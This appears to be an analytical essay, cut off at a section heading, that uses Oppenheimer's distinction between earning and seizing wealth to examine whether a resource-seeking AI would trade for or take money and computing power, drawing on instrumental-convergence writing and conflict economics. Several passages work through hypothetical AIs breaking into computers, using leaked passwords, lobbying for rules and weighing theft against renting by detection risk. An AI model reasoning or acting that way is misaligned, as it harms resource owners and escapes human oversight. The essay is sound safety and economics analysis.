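# Earning or seizing: the economic and political means of acquiring wealth as a frame for AI resource-seeking

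## Two ways of getting wealth, and the question they raise about AI

A person can acquire wealth by working and exchanging for it, or by forcibly taking what other people have made. In *The State*, a history of how governments arose, the sociologist Franz Oppenheimer (1908) called the first way the economic means and the second the political means. He thought that a contest between the two ran through all of world history.

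The distinction is also useful for thinking about AI. Some writers on AI safety argue that an AI system with almost any goal would find money, energy and computing power useful, and would try to get more of them. That argument leaves open whether the system would earn these resources or seize them. A system that earned them would be a trading partner, and perhaps an unwelcome competitor, while one that seized them would be a threat to whoever holds them now.

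### Work and robbery

In his second chapter, Oppenheimer argues that people have only two opposed ways to get the food, clothing and housing they need. He first calls these "work and robbery", then renames them the economic means and the political means. The economic means is one's own labour and the equivalent exchange of it for the labour of others. The political means is the "unrequited appropriation of the labor of others", meaning taking what somebody else has made and giving nothing of equal worth for it.

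He had two reasons for the change. First, readers in a society that treats property as inviolable associate the word "robbery" with crime and prison. But in his account, raiding by land and sea was a normal way of life for early peoples, and the warrior's trade was long the most respected occupation. Second, he wanted short, sharply opposed terms to use throughout the book.

"Political" is a slightly misleading word for the second way, because it covers a burglar as much as a conquering king. Both take wealth without giving anything in return. For Oppenheimer, the difference was that the king's taking was organised. He described the state as "an organization of the political means", a standing arrangement by which a victorious group lives off a defeated one.

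Oppenheimer wrote that philosophers of history had always noticed the opposition between work and robbery, and he named the sociologist Ludwig Gumplowicz of Graz as the pathfinder for the view that states come from conquest. But he complained that nobody had drawn the full consequence. He argued that work and robbery are different means to the same end, getting goods to consume, and called this the critical point of his reasoning. He accused Marx of missing it by listing slavery as an "economic category", which in his view confused the slave owners' purpose, ordinary wealth, with their means, force.

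An observer who knows only that a man wants grain cannot tell whether he will grow it or seize it. The observer also has to know how much effort and risk each course would involve and what the man would gain. Oppenheimer argued, for example, that where land is plentiful, a peasant gains nothing by raiding another peasant, because he could take only the kinds of goods he already has, and surplus grain soon spoils. Such peasants therefore stay peaceful, whereas the herdsmen and Vikings in his account were better placed to raid, and did. For a similar reason, he held that no state can arise until the economic means has created goods that somebody could take.

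### Socialist and libertarian readers

Oppenheimer's politics differed from those of the people who used his distinction most. He expected nations to progress toward liberal socialism, a society in which free competition would end monopoly. He traced the chief monopoly, a ruling class's control of land, to political power. The Nazi regime drove him out of Germany in 1933, and he died in the United States ten years later. His best-known followers were American libertarians. Albert Jay Nock and Frank Chodorov modelled their own writing against the state on his book, and the economist Murray Rothbard used Oppenheimer's theory in a defence of free markets.

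Rothbard changed Oppenheimer's test from whether an exchange was equivalent to whether it was voluntary, with the owner's consent. The two tests can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a farm worker accepts a low wage because one landlord holds all the land in the district. Rothbard would count the wage as exchange because the worker consented. A reader who follows Oppenheimer would ask how the landlord acquired the land. Which test is better depends on how much of today's property was originally acquired by force, which is itself disputed.

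Consent is a useful test for AI systems because outsiders can usually observe it. A firm that rents out a computer has agreed to the deal, unlike one whose computer someone breaks into. On this test, the economic means is one's own work or an exchange that the other side accepts. The political means is taking what others made without giving equal value in return, whether a state or a private robber does it. "Seizure" means taking resources against the holder's will.

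Rothbard added that exchange is moral and robbery immoral, which does not help predict what a robber will do. He also held that exchange expands production and benefits both sides, while robbery benefits the robber at the producer's expense and hinders production. If he was right, seizure reduces total wealth, but it does not necessarily reduce the robber's share, so a robber who cares only about his own share may keep robbing.

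### Why an AI system with almost any goal would seek resources

The best-known early statement of the AI claim is in *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Two of these are acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He pointed out that all computation and physical action need space, time, matter and usable energy, so having more of these helps with almost any goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses this passage as its central example.

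The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this observation into a thesis he named instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His second thesis was that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses imply that an observer who doesn't know a highly capable system's final goal can still guess some of its intermediate aims.

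Bostrom argued that even a system with a modest goal could find uses for more resources. A system with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that there really were 32, for as long as it had nothing more valuable to do. A system that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build computers and defences. He also expected the resources needed for expansion to fall steeply, since one self-copying space probe could begin settling much of the reachable universe.

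Gallow challenges the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory to work out which choices an agent would lean toward if its desires were selected at random. He found that its biases include favoring choices that leave less to chance and keeping its present desires. The second agrees with Bostrom, but the first falls short of a general tendency to seek resources. Even if convergence is much weaker than Bostrom thought, the choice between earning and seizing still arises for any acquisitive AI, meaning a system that pursues a goal of its own and seeks resources because they serve that goal.

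### Earning or seizing computing power

An acquisitive AI trying to prove a hard mathematical theorem might need more computing power than its operators have given it. It could write software for paying customers and rent machines with the money, or it could break into a university's computers and run its calculations there. An hour of computing helps the proof equally either way, so the two methods serve the same purpose, as Oppenheimer described. Instrumental convergence gives us reason to expect the AI to seek more computing time, but so far no reason to expect it to break in to get it.

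Omohundro (2008) warned that a chess-playing robot, without special precautions, would try to break into other machines and would acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) returned to the robot, which now needed computing power and money for chess books and tutors, and concluded that its innocent goal would lead it to break into computers and rob banks. He thought that systems in general would be motivated to obtain what others hold by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

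That list mixes Oppenheimer's two means. Trade belongs to the economic means, while theft, domination and murder belong to the political means. Manipulation is harder to place, because the victim agrees to the bargain but would have refused it if he had known the truth.

A step is also missing between the robot's need for money and the bank robbery. Omohundro supplied part of it when he observed that nothing in a simple chess goal counts against killing people. A system with such a goal will not avoid theft on moral grounds, but it may avoid theft that is slow or likely to fail, or that would lead the victims to shut it down and so prevent it from winning games. Omohundro's own remedy relies on such practical reasons. He compared the robot to a human sociopath, remarked that laws and their enforcement usually keep sociopaths from causing harm, and proposed a similar legal structure for machines,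 alongside cooperative goals. Law enforcement of that kind deters seizure without changing the system's goal.

Whether the theorem-prover does better to rent machine time or steal it can depend on how much it values future access, even if its goal and its lack of scruple stay the same. In an invented example, earning the rent for a block of machine time takes 40 hours of the system's effort. Breaking into the university takes 5 hours, with a one in ten chance that the owners notice afterwards and cut the system off from all future machines. If future access is worth 100 hours of effort to the system, the expected loss is 10 hours, which brings the total for the break-in to 15 and makes theft the better choice. If future access is worth 1,000 hours, the expected loss is 100, the total is 105, and the system does better to rent.

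Bostrom was more guarded than Omohundro about methods. He wrote that an observer can predict that agents will pursue the convergent aims, but not "the specific actions" they will take to achieve them. Much of the acquisition he described concerns uninhabited space, where there are no owners to take resources from. He allowed that agents might not find expansion worthwhile if they lacked technology that made it easy or had rivals of similar power, and he acknowledged that strategy among such rivals was poorly understood. A system with the goal of calculating digits of pi, he wrote, might work with people as long as that yielded the most digits, but once it expected more digits from destroying the human species, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

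Arbital states the general rule behind this caution, which is that showing a strategy beats doing nothing does not show that most agents would choose it. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. "Acquire resources" passes the test because it is so broad that the alternative is never acquiring any, which looks like a poor plan for nearly every goal. Narrower strategies need their own arguments. The entry rejects "trade with humans and obey property rights" as a convergent strategy, arguing that a superintelligent paperclip maker could get far more paperclips by expanding without regard for law or human welfare.

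The rule applies to seizure as well. "Take the machines from their owners" is also a narrow strategy, and the theorem-prover that values its future access at 1,000 hours would lose more by it than it gained. Seizure is worthwhile in Arbital's example because the paperclip maker is initially unopposed, so nobody can catch it, punish it or refuse to deal with it later.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) stated the claim about resource-seeking mathematically. Their agent acts in a universe of separate regions, and its actions in each region can use up resources or yield new ones. Suppose some course of action in a region yields more resources than it uses, and the surplus allows a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach with no extra resources. They proved that every optimal plan then draws resources from that region, even if the agent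 is indifferent to what happens there. They concluded that rational agents will tend to "seize" whatever resources are available.

They use "seizing" much more broadly than usual, to mean taking actions that enlarge the agent's pool of resources. This would cover writing software for a fee as well as breaking into a laboratory. One of their examples is building solar panels, which takes energy at first but later returns more. The theorem therefore covers both of Oppenheimer's means and cannot show which one an agent would use.

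In their discussion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that agents in their model trade and cooperate only while this brings in more than taking the resources "by force or other means" would. They were answering earlier arguments by Hall and Waser that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are profitable. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought it reasonable to assume that trade is the easiest route, but only while the AI system is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They argued that a system with a decisive advantage would take whatever yielded most, with little regard for whether it left the area habitable for people. Both sides compare the returns from trading and taking, but they disagree about how long trade will bring in more.

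Earning wealth does not guarantee safety either. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, in which he includes money, and asks whether this would disempower people. One party's gain need not be another's loss. If the theorem-prover grows rich by selling software, its customers get the software. But it might later use the money to reach a position where it could easily seize more.

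More recently, Thompson (2025) has used an economic model to argue that even an acquisitive superintelligence would refrain from full predation under fairly weak conditions. Omohundro also starts from a machine that wants more resources and has no affection for the people who hold them, but his example of a bank-robbing chess player points to a very different conclusion. People have long faced the same choice between earning and seizing wealth, as traders, raiders and rulers, and have done both. The question for both people and machines is which conditions move an actor from the economic means to the political.

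## Whether earning and taking can be told apart when property rests on force

A man who buys a loaf of bread seems to be using the economic means, because the baker agrees to the sale. But the baker can charge for the loaf only because he can keep it from people who do not pay. If a hungry man takes it without paying, the police will stop him, by force if necessary. Several writers on law and philosophy have argued from this that the economic means already contains the political means, because every exchange requires property and the state upholds property by force. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether an acquisitive AI would earn resources or seize them, because earning would itself be a kind of seizing.

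### The argument that all property rests on force

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made an early version of the argument in *Principles of the Civil Code*. He denied that there is any natural property. He defined property as a settled expectation of getting some advantage from a thing, and held that only law can make such an expectation secure. A hunter who has hidden his catch in a cave can count on eating it only while nobody finds the cave, he stays awake to guard it and he is stronger than his rivals. Once the hunters agree to leave each other's catch alone, they have made a first law and begun to create property. Bentham also held that the law cannot give anyone a right without burdening someone else, so one hunter's right to his catch imposes a duty on every other hunter to leave it alone.

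In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, the American law professor Robert Hale (1923) applied this kind of reasoning to modern wages and prices. He was reviewing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government protects property merely by stopping other people from using force against the owner. Hale replied that the law goes further and forbids them to handle the owner's goods even peacefully.

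Hale then imagined a worker with no property who refuses every job. He has to eat, but all the food in the community belongs to somebody, and the law forbids him to touch it without the owner's consent. He could grow his own, but in a settled country every field has an owner too. He could make goods to sell, but that takes machinery, which he may use only on its owner's terms. Hale concluded that the law of property as a whole coerces him into working, even though no statute orders him into a factory, because it leaves him to choose between wage work and starvation.

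Hale found that workers and customers use coercion too, since workers can withhold their labour and customers their money. An employer pays more than bare subsistence partly to avoid that harm. In his account, a person's income depends on how much trouble they could cause others by withholding what they control, whether land, money or skill.

Hale also compared a factory owner's price with the government's tax on tobacco. A consumer can escape either one by going without, yet people call the tax compulsory and the price voluntary. Carver answered that the government did not produce the tobacco. Hale replied that an absentee factory owner did not produce anything either. Providing a service bears on whether someone deserves the money, but he may still have collected it by coercion. Hale meant the word "coercion" to carry no moral judgment, so he was not condemning property.

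Roman lawyers separated *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. In *Property and Sovereignty*, the philosopher Morris Cohen (1927) argued that rule over things brings rule over people. He described a property right as a relation between an owner and other people, in essence the owner's right to exclude them. If neighbours need the owner's field to live, the owner can make them do what he wants. Cohen added that the law settles future incomes as well as present holdings. When a court rules that a gas company may earn 6 per cent on its investment, it awards the company a share of goods that nobody has produced yet. He compared this to a power to tax.

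The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel applied the argument to taxation. In *The myth of ownership* (2002), they call private property a legal convention that the tax system helps to define, and argue that nobody can therefore judge a tax by how much it takes from what people owned beforehand. *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, summarises their reasoning. Pretax income means income in the absence of taxes. Without taxes there would be no government, without government there would be anarchy, and under anarchy nobody would have an income. Pretax income is therefore zero, and nobody can have a claim to it. One difficulty is that income depends on many things besides government. Nobody would have an income without farmers either, but that does not entitle farmers to decide everyone else's share.

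### Replies from those who put property before law

John Locke argued in the late seventeenth century that property can exist before any government. In his view, a man owns his labour, so when he gathers acorns or clears unowned ground he makes the result his own, provided that he wastes nothing and leaves enough for others. Luis Cruz, who compares Locke with Jeremy Bentham, traces Locke's view to the need for self-preservation and Bentham's to the need to form expectations. As Cruz presents him, Bentham objects that one person cannot establish property alone, because it depends on people coordinating what they expect of each other.

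The twentieth-century American philosopher Robert Nozick defended markets on the basis of rights like Locke's. Murphy explains the position, though he does not share it, in Cato Unbound's *Coercion as a Political Concept* (2007). If people have rights to liberty and property before any institution exists, market exchange is what happens when everybody respects those rights. On this view, exchange and robbery remain different even though a policeman guarding the loaf and a robber both use force, because the policeman defends a right and the robber violates one.

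This reply works only if owners originally acquired their property fairly. Cohen said that few great fortunes were simply found, and that people had built them through the labour of many others, conquest and business manipulation. But he also gave a reason for respecting property with a bad history. If a family's remote ancestor took its land by force in the days of William of Normandy, and the family has held it in good faith ever since, its continued possession has created expectations in the family and its neighbours. Cohen thought it would be wrong to ignore the hardship and general insecurity that overturning those expectations would cause.

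Others reply that taxpayers do not pay voluntarily. Mises Wire's *Yes, Taxation Is Theft* suggests that anyone who doubts this should try withholding payment. But a shopper who takes a loaf without paying the baker will also have to deal with the police. *Taxation and the moral authority of conventions* defends an intermediate position. Taxation can be part of the conventions that create property, so a tax does not in itself infringe anyone's entitlement. But those conventions have a moral purpose, which sets some standards for what owners should have, and excessive taxation can violate those standards.

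Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher sympathetic to markets, applies Hale's reasoning to the human body in *Are markets coercive?* (2026). The right to one's own body, like a property right, is a right to exclude others that the state backs with force. By Hale's logic, a person who keeps both kidneys coerces a patient who will die without one. Hale could accept this, since he attached no blame to the word "coercion". But then every possible arrangement of rights is coercive, and the word no longer helps compare them. Zwolinski proposes grading coercion by how much the lost options matter, what alternatives remain and how directly one person controls another.

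Zwolinski's objection limits what follows from Hale's argument. Hale showed that the state's force stands behind the sale of a loaf, but a sale still has different consequences from a theft. After a sale, the baker will bake another loaf tomorrow and hope the customer returns, but may lock the door after a theft.

### Oppenheimer's argument from land

Oppenheimer had accepted part of the objection fifteen years before Hale published it. He wrote that employers no longer exacted hard labour by political right, but that it was "just as effectively forced from the laborers by their economic needs". He thought a ruling class had created those needs by closing off the land, so he did not accept that all exchange must be forced in this way.

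To show this, he attacked an old account of how class differences began. In that account, free and equal men settle a fertile country. The strong, clever and thrifty save, the careless do not, and the well-off lend to the poor until one class owns everything. Oppenheimer, following Marx, called this a "fairy tale". He argued that while free land remains, nobody will work for a landlord for less than he could earn on a plot of his own, and nobody will accept land as security for a loan when anyone can take land for free. A class without property could therefore arise peacefully only after people had occupied all the fertile land.

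He then checked whether Germany had reached that point. He put the country's farmland at 34 million hectares and its farming population, including labourers and their families, at 17 million. At five people to a family, that makes 3.4 million families, with 10 hectares each if they shared the land equally. He assumed that an average family could live on 7.5 hectares (30 *morgen*, an old German unit that he counted at four to the hectare). All the farming families together would have needed 25.5 million hectares, leaving 8.5 million, a quarter of the total and enough for more than a million further families.

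Germany nevertheless had a large class of landless labourers. Since nature had not made land scarce, Oppenheimer concluded that the scarcity was "legal", meaning that a ruling class had claimed the land and kept others from settling on it. Later in the book he described one way this happened. Kings made peace with lesser nobles at the peasants' expense, granting the nobles most of the peasants' common land.

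The calculation proves less than Oppenheimer claimed, because he divided the land only among farming families. Germany then had about 60 million inhabitants, and sharing the same land among all of them would have given each family of five less than 3 hectares. Oppenheimer could answer that townspeople live by trading with farmers and do not want plots. But then the amount of spare land depends on how many people would rather farm than work for wages.

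An average also cannot show how holdings became unequal. Conquest, debt, purchase and inheritance are all possible causes. Oppenheimer himself reported a case without force among the reindeer herders of northern Norway. A family there needed about 300 animals, and one with only 100 had to work for a richer owner. He thought the division of large herds among heirs and changes in luck kept such differences small until war and slavery made them permanent.

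Even so, his argument strengthens the earlier example of the farm worker whose district has only one landlord. Consent to a wage does not fully settle whether wealth was earned or taken, so other tests are needed too.

### Three tests for a transfer

The refusal test is whether the holder of a resource could say no and keep it. Nozick proposed a more refined version in a 1969 essay. As Murphy summarises it in Cato Unbound, a proposal is coercive if its recipient would prefer never to have received it. By this standard, a robber's demand for money is coercive, but an offer of five dollars an hour to wash dishes is not.

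The output test is whether transfers of a given kind raise or lower total production. Economists who defend markets for their results use a similar test, and Murphy points out that they do not need a moral concept of coercion to apply it. They can look for kinds of transaction that do not benefit both sides, and call them fraud where the problem is information and coercion where the problem is one party's capacity to decide.

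The weakness test is whether the acquirer would get less if the holder were better informed, better defended or less desperate. The economist Michael Munger has a related idea of "euvoluntary", or truly voluntary, exchange. He argues that circumstances can be coercive, and that this appears in an exchange as unequal bargaining power. Rothbard wanted to use the word "coercion" much more narrowly. In an essay on the economist Friedrich Hayek, carried by Mises Daily, he objected that Hayek counted a spouse's nagging as coercion alongside physical violence, even though the other spouse is free to leave.

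The table applies the tests to four familiar transfers and to three ways in which an AI system might acquire resources.

| Transfer | Could the holder refuse? | Does total output rise? | Does the acquirer gain from weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a loaf where several bakers compete | Yes | Yes | No |
| A tax | No | Depends on how the government spends it | Usually |
| A monopoly price | Yes, by going without | Yes compared with no sale, no compared with competition | Yes |
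| Enclosure of common land | No | Possibly | Yes |
| An AI buys computing time | Yes | Usually | Not if providers compete |
| An AI uses a leaked password | No | Usually not | Yes |
| An AI lobbies for a rule that favours it | Not individually | Depends on the rule | Often |

The tests agree about the loaf and the purchase of computing time, but disagree about several of the other cases. A taxpayer cannot refuse to pay, for example, but if the government spends the money on courts and roads, total output may well rise. A ruler may keep taxes moderate for selfish reasons, as in later models of "stationary bandits". Murphy and Nagel would dispute the refusal test itself here, because they think the taxpayer was never entitled to all of his pretax income, so the government has not taken something that was already his.

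A monopolist's customer can refuse to buy, so the sale counts as exchange under the refusal test. Under the weakness test it looks more like taking, since the customer has nowhere else to go. The result of the output test depends on what the sale is compared with. Hale noted that a monopolist deliberately limits output, so production is lower than it would be under competition, but it is higher than if the monopolist sold nothing.

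In an enclosure, a landlord fences off land where villagers have grazed their animals and puts it to his own use. Oppenheimer described a related change on feudal estates. Once lords could sell farm produce for attractive goods, they kept only as many peasants as they needed to get the most from the land, and the "net product" grew enormously. The net product is what remains after the workers' upkeep, so it can grow even if total output does not. If an enclosure did raise the total harvest, the refusal test would still class it as seizure. The landlord might also object that the land was always legally his and that the villagers grazed there only by custom. None of the tests can settle that dispute, because applying any of them requires already knowing who the holder is.

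An AI that logs in to someone's computers with a leaked password breaks nothing and threatens nobody. A definition of seizure that covered only physical violence would exclude this, but Hale's point about quietly handling other people's goods applies exactly. If the computers sat idle at night and the AI used them for valuable work, total output might even rise. Under the refusal test, the AI's use of them would still be seizure, because the owner had no chance to say no.

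Lobbying is the hardest case. Suppose an acquisitive AI, acting through its operator because the law treats the AI as property, persuades a legislature to require a licence for data centres, and only the operator's centres qualify. Rivals close and prices rise, but every customer afterwards agrees to the price. On the refusal test, each sale is exchange. If there was a seizure, it took place earlier, when the legislature changed the rules. Oppenheimer took a similar view of protective tariffs, which he saw as ruling classes using the state for their own benefit. But the licence might prevent serious accidents, and persuading a legislature by honest argument is an ordinary part of politics.

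### The baseline of entitlements

These disagreements arise largely because the tests need a baseline of who is entitled to what before they can class a transfer as exchange or seizure. Hale gave an example in which only the baseline separates a promise from a threat. A driver tells a pedestrian that he will take care not to hit him if the pedestrian pays a thousand dollars, and will otherwise do nothing. This has the form of a promise, since the driver offers to do something helpful for money, but most people would call it a threat because he already has a duty to stop. Hale warned that anyone who defines coercion by such duties, and then condemns an act because it is coercive, is reasoning in a circle.

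Nozick also discussed a moral baseline, on which a proposal is coercive if carrying it out would leave the other person worse off than if everyone acted as they morally should. Murphy doubted that this could settle disputes, because people disagree about the right baseline along political lines. He was replying to the economist Daniel Klein, who had polled other economists about minimum wage laws. More than half of those who favoured such laws generally did not think them coercive. Murphy concluded that there is no right answer to whether a minimum wage is coercive, and that the real dispute is about what rights people have and what governments should aim at.

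A judgment of an acquisition based on Oppenheimer's distinction is only as sound as its assumptions about who rightfully owned what beforehand. People who disagree about whether an enclosure was lawful or robbery, for example, will also disagree about whether the landlord earned the later rents.

Prediction is easier, because a forecaster only needs to know which baseline people will defend, not which one is just. An observer can discover the expectations that Bentham and Cohen described. A university that has always controlled its computers expects to keep controlling them. Whether or not it deserves them, it will probably look for an intruder, cut off his access and refuse to deal with him later, but it will keep renting to a customer who pays. In the earlier example of the theorem-proving AI, the case for renting depended on what the owners might do after a break-in, regardless of whether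 their title was just.

People's reactions are harder to predict when they have not yet formed clear expectations. Bentham thought that good laws should agree with what people generally expect, and that ideally the law should come before the expectation. An AI that copies text from public web pages might act before there is a law or a clear expectation. Some site owners might regard the copying as theft and fight it, while others might not care.

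A forecaster also has to watch for changes in the baseline. An AI that could get the licensing rule passed would have little need to steal passwords, and its transaction records would show only willing customers. The forecaster therefore has to consider whether the acquirer helped write the rules, as well as whether the holder agreed to the transfer under them.

The argument that property rests on force also helps predict how an AI might acquire resources. If owners keep their property only because somebody can defend it, an AI without scruples has a practical reason to pay only the owners whose property can be defended against it. A firm whose locks and lawyers stop human thieves may be as exposed to a more capable AI as Bentham's hunter was to a stronger rival. The AI might still prefer to pay if taking the firm's machines would use more of its resources than renting them, or if the firm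 would produce more for it when left alone.

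## Economic models of the choice between producing and taking

Economists have modeled how people, gangs and states choose between producing goods and fighting over them. In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) credit Trygve Haavelmo with the first such model, in 1954. Haavelmo's model had little influence, and the subject grew only decades later, led by Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman.

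Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* described two main methods of making a living, "production and exchange" and "predation and conflict". It quoted the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who had made nearly the same distinction as Oppenheimer. Hirshleifer added that each method has its own technology, since the skills for tilling land differ from those for capturing and holding it. He counted lawsuits, strikes and office intrigue as conflict too, so his second method is broader than seizure.

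### The contest function

The models need a rule for who gets what after a fight. Most use a contest function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its share of what they are fighting over. If the two sides put in efforts G₁ and G₂, the commonest version gives side 1 this share:

G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

The number m measures the decisiveness of fighting, or how strongly an advantage in effort affects the result. A side that puts in twice as much effort as the other gets a share of about 59 per cent if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1 and 80 per cent if m is 2. The share can also stand for a side's chance of winning everything. A side that doesn't mind risk will value the two equally.

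### A worked model

In a simple model from Garfinkel and Skaperdas's survey, two sides each have resources, such as labour and land. Each unit of resources can produce either one unit of goods or one unit of fighting effort. All the goods go into a common pool, and the contest function determines each side's share.

Suppose that each side has 100 units, m is 1 and both put 10 units into fighting. They produce 180 units of goods and get 90 each. If one side raises its fighting effort to 11, output falls to 179, but its share rises to 11/21 and it gets almost 94. The other side has the same reason to arm, so both keep raising their effort until a larger share would no longer make up for the lost output. That happens when each puts in 50, at which point output is 100 and each side gets 50. If either side alone moved to 49 or 51, it would end up with slightly less.

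In general, each side puts 100m/(1+m) units into fighting. If m is 0.5, each side puts in about 33 units, total output is 133, and each side gets 67. When fighting is more decisive (a higher m), both sides put more into it and produce less.

If property were secure, each side would produce and keep 100, and both would be better off. But neither can safely disarm alone, because even a tiny amount of fighting effort wins nearly the whole pool against an unarmed opponent.

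### The paradox of power

Sides with unequal resources can still end up with equal shares. Suppose one side has 60 units, the other has 140, and m is 1. Both again put 50 units into fighting, so the poorer side makes 10 units of goods and the richer side makes 90. Each side gets 50 of the 100 units produced.

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) gave this tendency its name. Hirshleifer observed that poorer or smaller contenders in a power struggle often improve their position relative to richer ones, although one might expect the strong to grow stronger. He argued that this happens because poorer contenders have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Here the poorer side uses five-sixths of its resources and the richer side just over a third.

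To see why, suppose that each side starts by putting half its resources into fighting, 30 units for the poorer side and 70 for the richer. Output is 100 units, of which the poorer side gets 30. If it put one more unit into fighting, its share would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, worth 0.7 units of goods. Output would fall by one unit, but the poorer side would bear only 30 per cent of that loss, or 0.3 units, so it gains by fighting harder. The richer side would gain 0.3 units from another unit of fighting and lose 0.7, so it does better to fight less. Both sides adjust until each puts 50 units into fighting.

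Both sides still end up with less than the 60 and 140 they would have under secure property. But a very poor side can gain from insecurity. With 40 units against 160, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still ends up with about 49 units of goods. The table compares the four cases.

| Resources of each side | m | Fighting effort | Total output | Each side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
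| 100 and 100 | 0.5 | 33 and 33 | 133 | 67 and 67 |
| 100 and 100 | 1 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 and 140 | 1 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 40 and 160 | 1 | 40 and 49 | 111 | 49 and 61 |

Hirshleifer found that the richer side improves its relative position only when fighting is decisive enough. The exact equality in the third row also depends on simplifying assumptions. If the sides dislike risk, or if their contributions to production complement each other, the richer side is more likely to win.

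A difference in skill can matter more than a difference in wealth. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) found that, other things being equal, an agent whose resources are more productive has less power. Suppose both sides have 100 units, but one side's units make four goods each while the other's make one. If m is 1, the more productive side puts only about 42 units into fighting, because each of those units could have made four goods. The less productive side puts in about 83. Output falls from a possible 500 to 250. The more productive side gets 83 of that and the other gets 167, which is more than the 100 it would have had under secure property.

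Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, kings and knights lived better than the people who fed them. They also cite Francisco Gonzalez, who showed that a producer may turn down a better technology even when it is free, because adopting it would give his rivals a reason to arm more heavily and leave him less able to resist them.

Skaperdas also found that two sides without property rights can avoid fighting, even if they meet only once. But one side may still dominate the other while they cooperate, so peace does not show that the terms were equal.

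### Defence and the survival of anarchy

In the worked model, the same effort serves for both attack and defence. Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995) separates the two by letting agents choose between offensive weapons and fortifications. It focuses on the possibility of a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and all property is fully secure.

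In a hypothetical example, a raider can make 10 units of goods with a week's work, or spend the week preparing a raid that would bring in 30 units from an open farm but only 6 from a walled one. Once the farmer builds a wall, the raider gains more by working. The farmer used resources to build the wall, but nobody made weapons and no police force was needed.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked how long anarchy can last. He defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources "without regulation from above". He distinguished it from chaos because each contestant settles on a balance between producing and fighting. Hirshleifer applied the idea to gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition, to miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and to animals that defend territory.

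He found that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (m is low enough) and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy or to something with no lasting structure.

In Hirshleifer's model, the balance between fighting and producing collapses once the decisiveness parameter m rises above one. That result depends on treating each contestant as a single actor. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) models the contestants as groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to the others, and finds that the balance can then remain stable even when m is above one.

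Producers can also respond to insecurity by making things that nobody can take. Suppose each side in the worked model could use its 100 units to make an inferior good worth 60 that is safe from capture. Fighting over the better good would leave each side with 50 when m is 1, so both make the inferior one and stop producing for exchange. Total output is 120 instead of the 200 that secure property would allow.

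### Roving and stationary bandits

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) studied takers who are already stronger than the people they rob. He began with roving bandits, who take everything and leave. When several of them compete for the same villages, the villagers have no reason to plant or build, and soon little remains for either the villagers or the bandits. Both can do better under what Olson called a stationary bandit, who settles down, keeps the others out and takes a regular share as tax.

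Suppose farmers produce 100 units when untaxed and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. A 90 per cent tax would bring in only 9 units, while a 50 per cent tax would bring in 25. A bandit who expects to collect every year therefore takes half and leaves the farmers the rest, even if he cares nothing for them.

Olson called this ruler's stake in his victims' future output an encompassing interest. It gives the ruler a reason to keep order and pay for things that make his subjects more productive. If he takes half of what they produce, a road that costs 20 units and adds 60 units of output brings him 30. A petty thief who takes 1 per cent of the district's output would gain only 0.6 from the same road, so he would not build it.

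The encompassing interest weakens when the ruler expects to lose power soon. Olson argued that an autocrat then gains by confiscating any asset whose tax yield during his remaining time in power is less than its full value. For example, a herd worth 100 units might yield 10 units of tax a year. A ruler who expects to last five years would collect only 50 units in tax, so he gains more by seizing the herd. A ruler who expects to last twenty years would gain more by leaving it, provided he does not discount later income too heavily.

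According to Eli Dourado's *An Olsonian puzzle*, Olson also expected self-interested majorities to tax less than a secure autocrat. Members of a majority earn part of the society's income themselves, so they lose income when high taxes discourage production. Olson's 1993 argument was informal, and he and Martin McGuire supplied formal proofs in a 1996 paper.

A stationary bandit's taxes remain seizure under the refusal test, but the farmer may still prefer him to a succession of roving bandits.

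The economist Tyler Cowen was not fully convinced that stationary bandits are so much better than roving ones in his Marginal Revolution post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006). He objected that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and he named Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who did not fit that description. A ruler may want obedience, military glory or a transformed society more than revenue.

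Even a ruler who wants only money may hold back growth. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite James Robinson's argument that development can threaten the ruler who promotes it. Trade enriches merchants who may demand a share of power, education makes subjects more aware of their position, and rebels can use new roads to reach the capital. The ruler may gain more by sending money abroad than by developing the country.

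### Bargains that nobody can enforce

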